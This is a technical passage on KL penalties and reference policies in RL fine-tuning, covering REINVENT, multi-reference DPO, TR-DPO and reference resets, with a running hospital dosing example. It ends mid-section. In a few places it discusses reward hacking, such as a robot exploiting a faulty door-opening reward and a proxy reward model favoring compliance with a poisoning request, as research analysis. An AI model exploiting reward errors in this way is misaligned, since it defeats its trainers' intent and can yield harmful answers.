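Rudner and colleagues disagree with Cohen and colleagues about whether restraint should be weak in unfamiliar situations, because they make different assumptions about the reward. Rudner and colleagues reward the robot hand for opening the door, which is exactly what they want. In situations the demonstrations don't cover, that reward is a better guide than the cloned policy, so the policy being trained should be free to follow it. Cohen and colleagues worry about a reward that is wrong in ways nobody has noticed, in which case the policy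 most needs restraint in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose the simulated hand could tear the door off its hinges and the program counted this as opening it. A reference with a variance of 1 would add only 2 nats for an action two units from its mean, so it would do little to discourage the trick. An overconfident reference would strongly discourage the trick, but also any clever legitimate movement equally far from its mean. It would also pull the policy towards an action that no demonstrator chose for that state, so it wouldn't make the policy behave like the demonstrators.

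Good calibration helps with the first aim because it keeps the penalty strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. For the second aim, trainers can use it to find where the reference policy can't predict what people would do, but it can't supply that missing information or make a faulty reward safe to follow. Trainers still need a rule for those situations, such as asking a person, and the KL penalty doesn't provide one.

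The hospital probably needs both kinds of treatment. If a pharmacist checks each sampled answer, the model can safely move away from an uncertain reference. If a learned reward model scores the answers instead, its scores will probably be least reliable for the drugs that are also missing from the example answers.

### REINVENT's version of the KL penalty

Drug designers can't synthesize and test every molecule that a program proposes, so they usually have to train it with uncertain rewards, which are predictions of how well each molecule would work. REINVENT, a program from AstraZeneca, handles this uncertainty by staying close to a model of known chemistry. *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* describes REINVENT as a de facto industry standard and says most of AstraZeneca's drug discovery programs use it.

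Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method. They trained a small neural network on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds with measured biological effects. The network writes each molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, so it is a language model with a vocabulary of atoms and bonds. They froze this network, which they call the Prior, as the reference. A copy, the Agent, was the policy they trained. The Agent's target for a molecule x is

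log P_target(x) = log P_prior(x) + w · S(x)

S is the molecule's score, and w is a fixed multiplier named sigma in the software. REINVENT reduces the squared difference between the Agent's log-probability and this target, which is called the "augmented likelihood".

The target is the logarithm of the optimal-policy formula given earlier, with w in place of 1/β and without the constant −log Z. Omitting that constant doesn't change the average update if every molecule is a fresh sample from the Agent. The Agent's probabilities must sum to 1, so the gradients of its log-probabilities, multiplied by any constant, average to zero over its own samples. REINVENT's average update therefore points in the same direction as the update for reward minus a KL penalty with β = 1/w. Many versions also replay old high-scoring molecules, which makes this equivalence only approximate.

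The Prior's log-probability alone would not adequately replace the KL penalty. Olivecrona and colleagues tested a version that maximized the sum of the score and this log-probability, which omits the part of KL divergence that rewards variety. That version drifted towards small, simple molecules with an average weight of 232, compared with 371 for the Prior and 367 for the Agent.

### A check on the formula

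One experiment is an unusually direct test of the optimal-policy formula. Olivecrona and colleagues trained the Agent to generate celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, using two Priors. The full Prior's training data included celecoxib and many similar molecules. For the reduced Prior, they removed 1,804 similar molecules from the training data. This lowered celecoxib's log-probability from −12.7 to −19.2, making it about 700 times less likely.

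The Agent based on the full Prior began to produce celecoxib after about 100 training steps, and the Agent based on the reduced Prior did so after 400. By step 1,000, about a third of the second Agent's output was celecoxib and another third was a close relative lacking one methyl group. The formula predicts these similar shares because the two molecules have nearly equal targets when w = 15. Celecoxib has a log-probability of −19.2 under the reduced Prior and a score of 1, so its target is −19.2 + 15 = −4.2. The relative has a higher log-probability, −15.2, but a lower score, 0.74, so its target is −15.2 + 0.74 × 15 = −4.1.

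In a related test, they rewarded moderate similarity to celecoxib. The Agent based on the reduced Prior did not reach the desired similarity at w = 12, but it did at w = 15, with slightly longer training. Loosening the penalty by raising w can therefore compensate for poor coverage in practice as well as in theory, at least when the score is accurate.

The reference also affects qualities that the score doesn't measure. Olivecrona and colleagues trained Agents to produce molecules that a classifier predicted would act on a dopamine receptor. They used two Priors and removed the known active molecules from the training data of one.

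| Measure | Full Prior | Reduced Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules predicted active, after training | 97% | 96% |
| Chance of a known active from the test set, before training | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| The same chance, after training | 4.0% | 1.5% |

The Agent based on the full Prior was still nearly three times as likely to produce a molecule with confirmed activity, although the classifier's predictions would suggest that the two Priors were equally good. Reinforcement learning had multiplied the chance by hundreds for both without closing the gap. In each of these experiments, the Prior was both the reference and the initial policy, so the results can't separate the effects of the two roles.

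### Removing the link to the Prior

Olivecrona and colleagues tested a deliberately simple reward, given for any valid molecule that contained no sulphur. Without the Prior, their reference policy, in the loss, the model learned to generate long chains of carbon atoms. About 98% of its output was valid and sulphur-free, but the average molecular weight rose to 585 and the average number of rotatable bonds rose from about 5 to 30. The Agent that stayed close to the Prior avoided sulphur just as reliably and kept the other properties almost unchanged.

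In *ACEGEN*, Bou, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect on a wider set of tasks. They rebuilt REINVENT from separate components and removed them one at a time, training on 23 design tasks with 10,000 molecules each. All the runs started from the same pretrained network, so this comparison isolates the reference's effect, unlike the celecoxib test. The figures are averages over the tasks.

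| Replay of good molecules | Link to the Prior | Average score of the ten best | Molecules passing chemistry filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.641 | 62% |
| No | Yes | 0.643 | 67% |
| Yes | No | 0.689 | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.682 | 66% |

The link to the Prior raised the share of acceptable molecules by 3 to 5 percentage points and hardly changed the best scores. Even this modest benefit is partly due to how acceptability was measured, since one of the filters rejects molecules that differ too much from the Prior's training data. However, the policy had little time to drift over 10,000 molecules, whereas the sulphur experiment ran for 1,000 updates, with 128 molecules per update for the Agent, and used a reward that was far easier to exploit.

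Weakening the regularization had a larger effect. With looser settings, tuned for high benchmark scores, only 30% of REINVENT's molecules passed the filters, compared with 64% under the original settings. But after Bou and colleagues discarded the failures and required the ten best molecules to differ from one another, the looser version scored higher (0.698 versus 0.645). Drug designers can accept many poor molecules if software can easily remove them.

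Putting the filters into the reward worked less well. It raised the share of REINVENT's molecules that passed to 81%, but lowered the score of the best diverse molecules from 0.645 to 0.623. The other algorithms in the comparison also did worse. Bou and colleagues suggest that this may be because they gave failing molecules a score of zero, which doesn't show the model how close a molecule came to passing. They conclude that a reference can make it easier to get good chemistry from a simple reward.

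### General and focused priors

Drug designers often adapt the network to their target before reinforcement learning. *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with a small set of molecules, such as those known to act on a particular protein, so that the network produces relevant molecules sooner. The software takes the reference and the initial policy as separate files, so a designer can start from the adapted network and keep the general Prior as the reference, or use the adapted network for both. *De novo design of new chemical entities for SARS-CoV-2 using artificial intelligence* reports a regularized method meant to preserve what the network learned during both pretraining and adaptation.

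Rossen, Sirockin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffold Hopping with Generative Reinforcement Learning*, compared general and focused networks. They wanted molecules with the same outer groups and three-dimensional shape as a known drug candidate but a different core. For each of four protein targets, they trained one Agent from a general ChEMBL network and another from a copy adapted to the known candidate alone. They stopped the adaptation when the copy was generating that candidate more than 5% of the time.

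The adapted networks learned to include the required outer groups faster than the general network on all four targets. On two targets, the general network never produced a design scoring above 0.4, even after 2,000 rounds of 64 molecules. On the other two, both networks eventually reached similar scores and shared at least half of their ten most common cores. Rossen and colleagues found no loss of unique designs from adapting the network to a single molecule.

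This supports adapting the model before reinforcement learning in a specialized domain. It is weaker evidence about which reference to use. Rossen and colleagues say they computed the penalty with the original Prior, and describe it as a measure of fit to ChEMBL. The general network may therefore have been the reference in both arms, though their description could also fit the adapted network.

They set w to 128, equivalent to a β of about 0.008, which also suggests that the starting point was the main cause. At this setting, an improvement of 0.1 in the score outweighs a 360,000-fold drop in probability under the reference. Loeffler and colleagues showed how weakly this constrains the Agent by rewarding molecules several times heavier than ordinary drugs. The Agent learned to produce molecules to which the Prior gave a probability below one in 10³². When they reversed the reward, it returned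 to small molecules within about 50 rounds. The general network probably failed to find good designs because it never sampled a molecule with all the required groups, which is the sampling trap described earlier, and not because of such a weak penalty.

### Adjusting for uncertainty in the reward

A focused prior can direct the search towards relevant molecules, but it doesn't make the scoring model more accurate. In *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, Medina and Janet (2026) left REINVENT's general Prior unchanged and used the scoring model's uncertainty instead. In their most informative test, they trained one model on 800 molecules to predict activity against EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. They treated the predictions of a second model, trained on about 36,000 molecules, as the true activity.

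With ordinary REINVENT training, the first model's predictions rose steadily but the second model's did not. The first model overrated the molecules, and its error grew as training continued. Understandably, the reference had not kept the Agent within the range where the scores were accurate, because the Prior had learned what drug-like molecules look like in general but not which ones the small scoring model could score accurately.

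Medina and Janet tried adding certainty to the score, so that the Agent received a higher score for molecules with more certain predictions. They also tried leaving the score alone and giving uncertain molecules less weight in each update. This weighting raised the share of apparent successes that the larger model confirmed from about 50% to 75%, and nearly doubled the number of confirmed successes. Adding certainty to the score barely changed either figure in this test. Medina and Janet suggest that adding certainty to the score distorts the objective, because a more certain prediction doesn't make a molecule more active.

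The "truth" here is another model trained on overlapping data, and no laboratory tested the designs. The result still offers a way to combine the aims of the robot and open-mindedness work. Trainers can let the policy move away from an uncertain reference policy where the reward is reliable, and learn less from the reward where it is unreliable. This requires uncertainty estimates for both the reward and the reference.

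The hospital could do this by training several reward models on its pharmacists' comparisons and giving less weight to answers on which the models disagree. The method would miss errors that all the models share, so pharmacists would still need to check some of the high-scoring answers.

### What carries over to language models

Mittal and colleagues showed with sharpened references that overconfidence in the reference matters for text as well as for robot actions. The hospital should therefore test a reference's confidence on dosing questions that its example answers don't cover, because accuracy on familiar questions wouldn't reveal the overconfidence that ruined the door task.

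The numbers from the robot experiments don't apply to language models. A Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the distance between two actions, while the penalty for choosing an unlikely word depends only on its probability. A word with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy adds about 14 nats, compared with 125 in the robot example, though small penalties can add up over a long answer. The cloned robot policies also had no earlier training and learned from at most a few thousand steps in the door task. A chat model is trained on a vast amount of text before its first specialist example, so its confidence may not collapse in the same way.

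The Gaussian process is hard to transfer too. It needs a measure of similarity between situations, and a small difference in a patient's notes can completely change the right dose. It also needs more computation as the amount of data grows. On the running task, Rudner and colleagues found that a round of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 data points and 47 seconds with 15,000, compared with 12 seconds for a neural network. That is practical for a robot with a few demonstrations but not for a model trained on billions of words.

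In molecule design, software can tell almost instantly whether a SMILES string describes a possible molecule and whether it contains a known toxic group. REINVENT's users can therefore loosen the penalty, generate thousands of candidates and keep the few that pass. The hospital could automate a few such checks, such as rejecting any dose above a drug's stated maximum, but no program can quickly confirm that an explanation is sound or that the model has considered a patient's other medicines.

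Forgetting also matters less for REINVENT than for the hospital's model. REINVENT's original network has three layers of 1,024 units and only generates molecules, so it has no other abilities to lose. Loeffler and colleagues point out that the usual aim of a run is to produce high-scoring molecules, not a new model. If the Agent forgets most of chemistry, its users can keep the molecules and start the next project from the original Prior. The hospital has to keep the model it trains, even if training has made it less likely to decline dangerous requests.

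## Theory and tests of several references used together

The hospital wants to keep both the general chat model's refusals and the adapted copy's knowledge of dosing. It could penalize departures from both models, and their disagreement might also show where neither can be trusted. But if the usual penalties are added together, the tuned model will rarely give a response that either reference would almost never give. This protects refusals the adapted copy has lost, but it also blocks good doses that only the adapted copy would suggest. In the one experiment that compared seven references used together with each used alone, combining them rarely helped.

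### Adding up the penalties

With several references π₁, π₂ and so on, the trainer can give each a weight α_k, with the weights summing to 1, and maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · Σ α_k KL(π ‖ π_k)

*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) starts from this objective but solves only an approximation to it. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) gives the exact solution, which other researchers had derived earlier that year.

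The derivation is short. For a single answer, the summed penalty is log π − Σ α_k log π_k, because the weights on log π add up to 1. The second term is the logarithm of g = π₁^α₁ · π₂^α₂ · …, the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. These means add up to a total F that is at most 1, so dividing by F turns them into a probability distribution:

Σ α_k KL(π ‖ π_k) = KL(π ‖ g/F) − log F

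Because the normalizer F doesn't depend on the policy, several reverse-KL penalties are equivalent to a single penalty towards the normalized geometric mean, g/F. The optimal-policy formula given earlier then applies with g/F as the reference. A PPO trainer only needs to replace the single reference log-probability with a weighted average over the references. In DPO, F cancels, and the reference margin becomes the weighted average of the references' margins.

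The leftover term, −log F, measures how much the references disagree about a prompt. It is zero when they agree completely and grows as they diverge. Training can't change it, so it has no effect on the policy. To use disagreement as a warning, the trainers would have to estimate it separately and then act on it, for example by sending the prompt to a pharmacist. Agreement between the references would be weak evidence that they are right, since the adapted copy inherits many of the base model's errors. In the three-answer example, both references give the plausible but wrong dose a probability of about 89%, and no way of averaging them lowers that.

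Forward KL combines the references differently. The sum Σ α_k KL(π_k ‖ π) equals a single forward KL penalty towards the references' arithmetic average, weighted by α_k, plus a constant. This is because the policy π enters the sum only through log π(y), multiplied by the weighted average of the references' probabilities for y.

### How MRPO arrives at a harmonic mean

Le and colleagues call their method Multi-Reference Preference Optimization, or MRPO. They replaced the weighted average of the logarithms, Σ α_k log(π/π_k), with the logarithm of the weighted average, log Σ α_k(π/π_k). Jensen's inequality guarantees that the second is at least as large as the first. MRPO therefore overstates the penalty, which makes its objective a lower bound on the original. The best policy for this bound is the usual formula with the reference replaced by

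h(y) = 1 / Σ ( α_k / π_k(y) )

This is the weighted harmonic mean of the references' probabilities, and MRPO is DPO with h as the reference.

The table continues the dosing example with equal weights on the base and adapted models. As before, the correct dose earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0. Every row uses a single reverse-KL penalty towards the named reference.

| Reference | Its probability for the correct dose, before normalization | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
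|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.001 | 96% | 0.7% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.002 | 98% | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean | 0.010 | 99.6% | 7% |
| Ordinary average | 0.051 | 99.9% | 28% |
| Adapted model alone | 0.100 | 99.96% | 45% |

At β = 0.5, every combination does worse than the adapted model alone, and the harmonic mean does little better than the base model. (Forward KL towards the ordinary average would allow about 55%, because it penalizes additions so lightly.)

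The same numbers look much better if the roles are reversed. Suppose a user asks for help with a poisoning. The base model complies 0.1% of the time, the adapted copy has lost some of that caution and complies 10% of the time, and a faulty reward model scores complying one point higher than refusing. The percentages in the table are then almost exactly the chances of a harmful answer. At β = 0.5, the geometric mean cuts that chance from 45% to 7%, and the harmonic mean cuts it to under 2%.

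A fixed set of weights can't suit both prompts. But the derivation treats each prompt separately, so the weights could vary with the prompt. The hospital could put nearly all the weight on the adapted model for dosing questions and on the general model for everything else. It wrote the training prompts, so it mostly knows which ones are about dosing. The difficult prompts would be those that belong to both groups, such as a question about how much of a drug would kill a patient with kidney failure.

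The three averages differ even more on long answers, where the references' log-probabilities can be tens or hundreds of nats apart. The harmonic mean then follows whichever reference gives the answer the lowest probability, and the weights hardly matter. If that reference is the base model, cutting its weight from an equal share to 1% would raise the log of the harmonic mean by only about 4 nats. The harmonic mean therefore resembles the pessimistic imitator described earlier, but without the option of asking for help.

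The ordinary average instead depends mostly on whichever reference gives the answer the highest probability. With two equally weighted references, a policy's divergence from the average is never more than 0.69 nats above its divergence from either one. At β = 0.1 that is at most 0.07 points of reward, a small penalty for ensuring that the base model can't suppress the adapted model's knowledge. The drawback is that an error likely under either model is penalized almost as little as it would be with that model as the only reference.

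### Weighting by confidence, and clipping

For each preference pair, MRPO weights the references in proportion to the size of their margins, whether or not they rank the pair correctly. On the pair of correct and plausible wrong doses, the base model's margin is −6.8 and the adapted model's is −2.2. MRPO would give the base model 76% of the weight because it favors the wrong dose more strongly. Le and colleagues present the rule as suitable for references whose mistakes are not too large, and a model whose confidence is poorly calibrated in a new domain may not meet that condition.

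Training also became unstable when references from different families gave probabilities that were too far apart. Le and colleagues therefore clip each additional reference's log-probability to within a set percentage of the initial model's, usually about 5% on each side.

Clipping can discard the information the second model was meant to supply. Suppose Llama, the initial model, gives the better answer a log-probability of −310 and the worse one −300, while Mistral gives them −400 and −420. Mistral ranks the pair correctly. Clipping changes its values to roughly −325 and −315, which are just Llama's values increased in magnitude by about 5%, so the worse answer now ranks higher.

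### What Le and colleagues found

Le and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on three small preference datasets, with a Mistral-based model as the second reference. Ordinary DPO used only the initial Llama model as its reference. A third method summed a separate DPO loss for each reference. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | DPO | Summed DPO losses | MRPO |
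|---|---|---|---|
| 364 general pairs | 93.9% | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| 502 pairs about AI | 94.4% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| 2,178 maths pairs | 54.8% | 45.6% | 61.3% |

The maths data come closest to an unfamiliar domain, since ordinary DPO's accuracy there was barely better than guessing. However, this accuracy measure depends on the reference as well as the policy. It counts a pair as correct if the policy's margin is higher than the reference's, so a policy margin of −1 is wrong against a reference margin of −0.5 but right against one of −3. A combined reference that ranks pairs badly can therefore raise the score even if the policy hasn't improved.

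Le and colleagues also fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and ran six standard tests, whose scores don't depend on the reference. MRPO with three references beat DPO by about one point on average for each of the three models they trained. For the Mistral-based model, the average rose from 65.0 to 66.1, and nearly all of the gain came from one test of school-level maths, which rose from 53.7 to 60.5. That gain is unlikely to have come from knowledge in the two added references, Llama and Qwen, because they scored only 23.9 and 21.1 on the maths test, while the Mistral-based model scored 49.6 before training.

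No run used the second model as the only reference, so the gains could come from changing the reference rather than from combining several. The hospital's plan most resembles a smaller test that paired Llama with a copy of itself fine-tuned on general instructions. Using both models raised accuracy on the maths pairs from 54% to 56%, or about five more of the 242 test pairs. The pairing with Mistral reached 61%, but fell to 45% without clipping.

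### Seven references against one

Wu and Echarghaoui tested more references and included the missing comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: the initial model, two other Qwen models, and one each from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. They used 5,000 training pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF and repeated each run with three or five random samples of the data. They measured accuracy using only the policy's probabilities, so the reference couldn't affect the score directly.

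They compared several ways of setting the weights, most of them with both the harmonic mean and the summed DPO losses.

| Rule | What determines a reference's weight |
|---|---|
| MRPO's own rule | Its confidence on the current training pair |
| Validation confidence | Its average confidence on held-out pairs |
| Validation accuracy | The share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly |
| Sliding window | Its confidence on the previous batch |
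| Thompson sampling | Whether held-out accuracy rose after earlier batches that used it |

On SafeRLHF, all the new rules beat MRPO's own, but DPO with a single reference, for six of the seven possible references, beat every combination. The same was true on UltraFeedback, except that weighting by validation accuracy, with summed losses, did slightly better than any single reference. The error bars were wide enough that this difference could be chance.

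Much of the difference between the rules comes from Phi-3, the largest reference. It was the most often wrong of the seven but also the most confident, so the rules based on confidence gave it most of the weight. Weighting by accuracy avoided this. It also kept the weights fairly even, because the other references were about equally accurate, and this may have helped as much as the accuracy information did. Thompson sampling, which uses one reference per batch and gradually favours those that seem to work, had little to learn from because roughly 30% to 40% of batches left held-out accuracy unchanged.

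Overconfidence is a more serious fault in MRPO's rule than overfitting, which is Wu and Echarghaoui's objection. They say the rule overfits because it sets the weights using the same labelled pair it trains on, but it uses only the size of each margin, so swapping the labels would leave the weights unchanged.

Summed DPO losses generally did as well as the harmonic mean or better, which contradicts Le and colleagues. Their proof that MRPO updates the policy more strongly than summed losses on pairs it still gets wrong fails when one reference gives both answers much lower probabilities. Suppose the initial model gives the better and worse answers log-probabilities of −200 and −190, and the second reference gives both −150. The harmonic mean follows the initial model, so at β = 0.1 the gradient weight starts at 0.50. With summed losses it starts at 0.62, because the second reference, which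 does not favor the worse answer, still contributes.

MRPO's own rule and the sliding window also crashed on UltraFeedback, under both kinds of loss. Wu and Echarghaoui suspect that long answers make the calculation unstable. But they divide log-probabilities by answer length, which should keep the numbers small, so a software fault seems at least as likely.

Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent, that the policy learns mostly from the preference pairs, and that the choice of reference matters little. Their settings made that result likely. They divided each log-probability by the answer's length and used β = 0.1. A difference of one nat per token between the policy's margin and the reference's is large, but at that setting it moves the gradient weight only from 0.500 to 0.525. They did not tune β, and most of their references were about equally good.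 In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, which used ordinary DPO and several values of β, a badly matched reference made one model's output degenerate.

The evidence against combining references is therefore stronger than the evidence that any reference will do, but it covers only one small model, general instructions and safety preferences. According to Wu and Echarghaoui, the researchers who derived the exact solution tested it with only two references. Neither Le and colleagues nor Wu and Echarghaoui combined a general model with a copy adapted to a domain that the general model handled badly. Such a test would also need runs with the adapted copy as the only reference.

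### Averaging the models' weights

Trainers can also average the models' weights and use the resulting single model as the reference. A related method averages successive versions of the policy during training, so the reference changes over time. Averaging separate models works only if they have the same architecture. In practice, they should also descend from the same base model, because networks trained separately from scratch arrange their knowledge differently and averaging them usually produces a useless model. The hospital's general model and adapted copy meet both conditions.

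Averaging the two models' weights may give a model close to the geometric mean of the two. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities, so averaging two models' scores gives the normalized geometric mean of their next-token probabilities. If the scores change roughly linearly as the weights move from one model to the other, the model with averaged weights will have roughly the average scores. Using it as the reference would then approximate two reverse-KL penalties with less compute, but it would also give a good dose a low probability whenever the general model gave that dose a probability near zero.

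The approximation gets worse as adaptation moves the copy further from the original, so it is less safe after long further pretraining than after brief SFT. The hospital can check it by running all three models on a few hundred of the pharmacists' answers. If the averaged model's log-probabilities fall well below the average of the other two models' log-probabilities, it has lost coverage that a true geometric mean would have kept. Le and colleagues, like Wu and Echarghaoui, combined probabilities rather than weights, so their results apply to averaged weights only as far as the approximation holds.

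### Memory and mismatched tokens

Wu and Echarghaoui's seven references have about 44 billion parameters in total, nearly 90 times as many as the model they trained. Holding them all in memory at 16-bit precision would take about 88 gigabytes. DPO avoids this because its answers are fixed in advance, so Wu and Echarghaoui could run the references before training and store the log-probabilities. With two references and ten thousand pairs, the hospital would need to store only 40,000 numbers. PPO generates new answers during training, and every reference must score each one, so the scores can't be computed in advance.

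Models from different families also split text into different tokens. Trainers can't average their next-token probabilities directly, because the models' lists of possible tokens don't match. They can still combine probabilities for whole answers, since each model can score the text with its own tokens.

A subtler problem is that dividing by length in tokens can distort comparisons between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models both give an answer a total log-probability of −100, but one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 80. Their averages per token are −2 and −1.25, so the first model appears much less confident in the answer, even though both assign it the same probability. Drug names make such differences more likely, since a tokenizer tends to break words that were rare in its training data into many tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead would put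 the two models on the same scale. The general model and its adapted copy don't need this correction, provided the hospital adds no new tokens during adaptation.

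## Training runs that update or drop the reference

During a long training run, the policy can become much better than the reference chosen at the start, and the penalty then limits further improvement. The hospital could replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy every few hundred steps. In one set of experiments, this worked better than any reduction in β. But each replacement lets the policy move further, so after several replacements the penalty no longer keeps it close to the general chat model. The hospital could also train with no reference at all, which is much safer when a program can check the answers than when a reward model scores them.

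### Why a fixed reference can stall a long run

Under the optimal-policy formula, training against a fixed reference stops changing the policy once every answer has the same reward after its penalty, β log(π/π_ref), is subtracted. At that point, making any answer more likely would add more penalty than reward. In the dosing example with the base reference and a β of 0.5, this happens when the correct dose has a probability of only 0.7%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that real runs with checkable rewards also stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from the fixed reference dominates the objective.

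*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a run can also stall when the penalty is weak or absent. Suppose the model gives the correct dose 10% of the time (reward 1), an acceptable dose 80% of the time (reward 0.9), and a dangerous dose 10% of the time (reward 0). If the model has one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step raises the average reward but makes the correct dose less likely. The acceptable dose appears eight times as often as the correct one, so it contributes more to the update and gains probability from both of the others.

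In this small example, the drop is slight and later reverses. Huang and colleagues construct a much worse case, in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising, and then the reward plateaus for a long time. They call this "coverage collapse". A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it, because any penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final policy takes effect only after the best answer has become extremely rare.

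Replacing the reference regularly avoids this trade-off. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the current reference in each stage, and the policy can still reach the optimum over several stages. Huang and colleagues prove this for simplified models that learn on top of frozen features. The collapse comes from a case built to produce it, so the theory doesn't show how often collapse happens in practice.

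### Replacing the reference during DPO

The simplest schedule changes the reference between portions of the data. In stepwise DPO, the main proposal of *sDPO*, trainers split the preference data into parts and run DPO on the first. The resulting model becomes the initial policy and the reference for the next part. *sDPO* tested this on an SFT version of SOLAR 10.7B, with about 12,000 pairs from one dataset and then about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. The table shows the mean reference margin on the UltraFeedback pairs.

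| Reference | Mean margin |
|---|---|
| SFT model | −38.60 |
| Model from step one | −25.10 |
| Model from step two, already trained on these pairs | 84.35 |

The first step reduced the average misranking by about a third without using any UltraFeedback pairs. The last figure probably reflects overfitting, and *sDPO* warns that trainers could accidentally cause the same problem. Developers of open models often don't say exactly what data they used, so a downloaded reference may already have been trained on the pairs a trainer plans to use. *sDPO* says only that such a reference may be undesirable, and Pre-DPO, described earlier, deliberately uses one and beats ordinary DPO. Still, the hospital should measure an outside model's margins before training. A large positive average margin on supposedly unseen pairs would suggest an overlap.

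Stepwise DPO averaged 74.31 on four standard tests, while ordinary DPO on all the data at once averaged 72.67. But the advantage depended on starting with the dataset that the SFT model ranked best. When *sDPO* split the same data at random, the average was 72.56, so replacing the reference partway through did not help by itself.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference during DPO training. The periodic version copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The gradual version moves the reference's weights a fraction α of the way towards the policy's after every step.

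Their reason is that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones, leaving more probability for text that appears in no pair. By then, the gradient may be too weak to reverse this. Replacing the reference with the current policy returns every pair to a gradient weight of one half. For misranked pairs, this counteracts the premature fading that HyPO addresses by clipping. In the earlier example, the weight rises from 0.119 to 0.5. However, the reset also restores the weight on pairs the policy has already learned, so training keeps adjusting the policy on them unnecessarily.

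The gradual version worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At those values, the reference is on average no more than one step behind the policy, so the two margins stay almost equal and nearly every pair keeps a weight close to one half. This weighting is close to the unweighted update that led Rafailov and colleagues' model to repeat a single word. The good result is therefore surprising, and a longer run at this setting might go wrong.

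Gorbatovski and colleagues report that TR-DPO improved on DPO's win rate by 8.4% when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. With Llama-3-8B, TR-DPO gained 9.5 points on a test of general instructions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results on the same summarization task. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained four models with both methods, and the differences ranged from 1.4 points in favour of DPO to 1.8 in favour of TR-DPO. They used a reward model as the judge, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used GPT-4, which may explain part of the disagreement.

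Trainers can also update the reference only after the policy has moved a set distance from it. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) checks every 100 steps and replaces the reference if the average divergence over the last 100 batches exceeds a threshold. According to the paper, very frequent updates may hinder convergence because the objective keeps changing.

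### Moving averages and hard resets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a moving average can update the reference in the same gradual way. The study described earlier, which compared PPO with DPO on coding problems, tested this method with PPO on a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model. The table shows the share of APPS problems for which at least one of five programs passed the tests.

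| Difficulty | Fixed reference | Moving-average reference |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Interview | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Competition | 7.5% | 9.1% |

One paper suggests that a fixed reference can tie the policy too closely to the SFT model on hard tasks. In the same paper, a moving-average reference barely changed a chat model's reward score, which went from 0.716 to 0.718.

Hard resets replace the reference all at once. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over eight consecutive runs, totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours. The tasks were maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with answers that a program could check. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, the researchers copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's record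 of past gradients.

The clearest evidence comes from the end of the first run. Extending it without a reset caused scores on competitive programming problems to drop sharply, while resetting and resuming with the same settings let scores keep improving. Several later runs also changed other things, such as the data, the number of answers sampled per prompt or the maximum answer length. The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these gains come from the whole training recipe. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

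*Scaling Up RL* says resets are needed because the KL term can come to dominate the loss. This is hard to reconcile with its β of 0.0001, at which a divergence of 100 nats on an answer adds a penalty of only 0.01. The penalty could still spike occasionally, because the paper's estimate of the divergence includes the ratio π_ref/π. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of one in 10,000 and the reference gives one half, that token alone adds about 0.5 to the loss. But stability might also have returned because the optimizer was cleared, and no run reset only the reference or only the optimizer.

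Updating the reference during training can also limit how fast a policy changes without limiting how far it eventually moves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for shorter reasoning. A policy that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The paper therefore penalizes distance from a recent copy of the policy, which limits sudden changes but still allows the answers to become much shorter over time.

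### Is a reset more than a smaller β?

If each stage reaches its optimum, the effect of resets is easy to calculate. The first stage multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second stage starts from the result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages,

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

where π_0 is the original reference. This is also the best policy for a single stage with a penalty weight of β/k, so in theory a trainer could skip the resets and use a smaller β.

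Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this works in practice. They used GRPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with a strong "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the pairs used to train a second reward model, and the policies learned only from the second model's scores. The gold model then evaluated the finished policies, which could reveal whether a policy had exploited errors in the second model. The table shows how often the gold model rated a policy's summary above the reference summary in the dataset.

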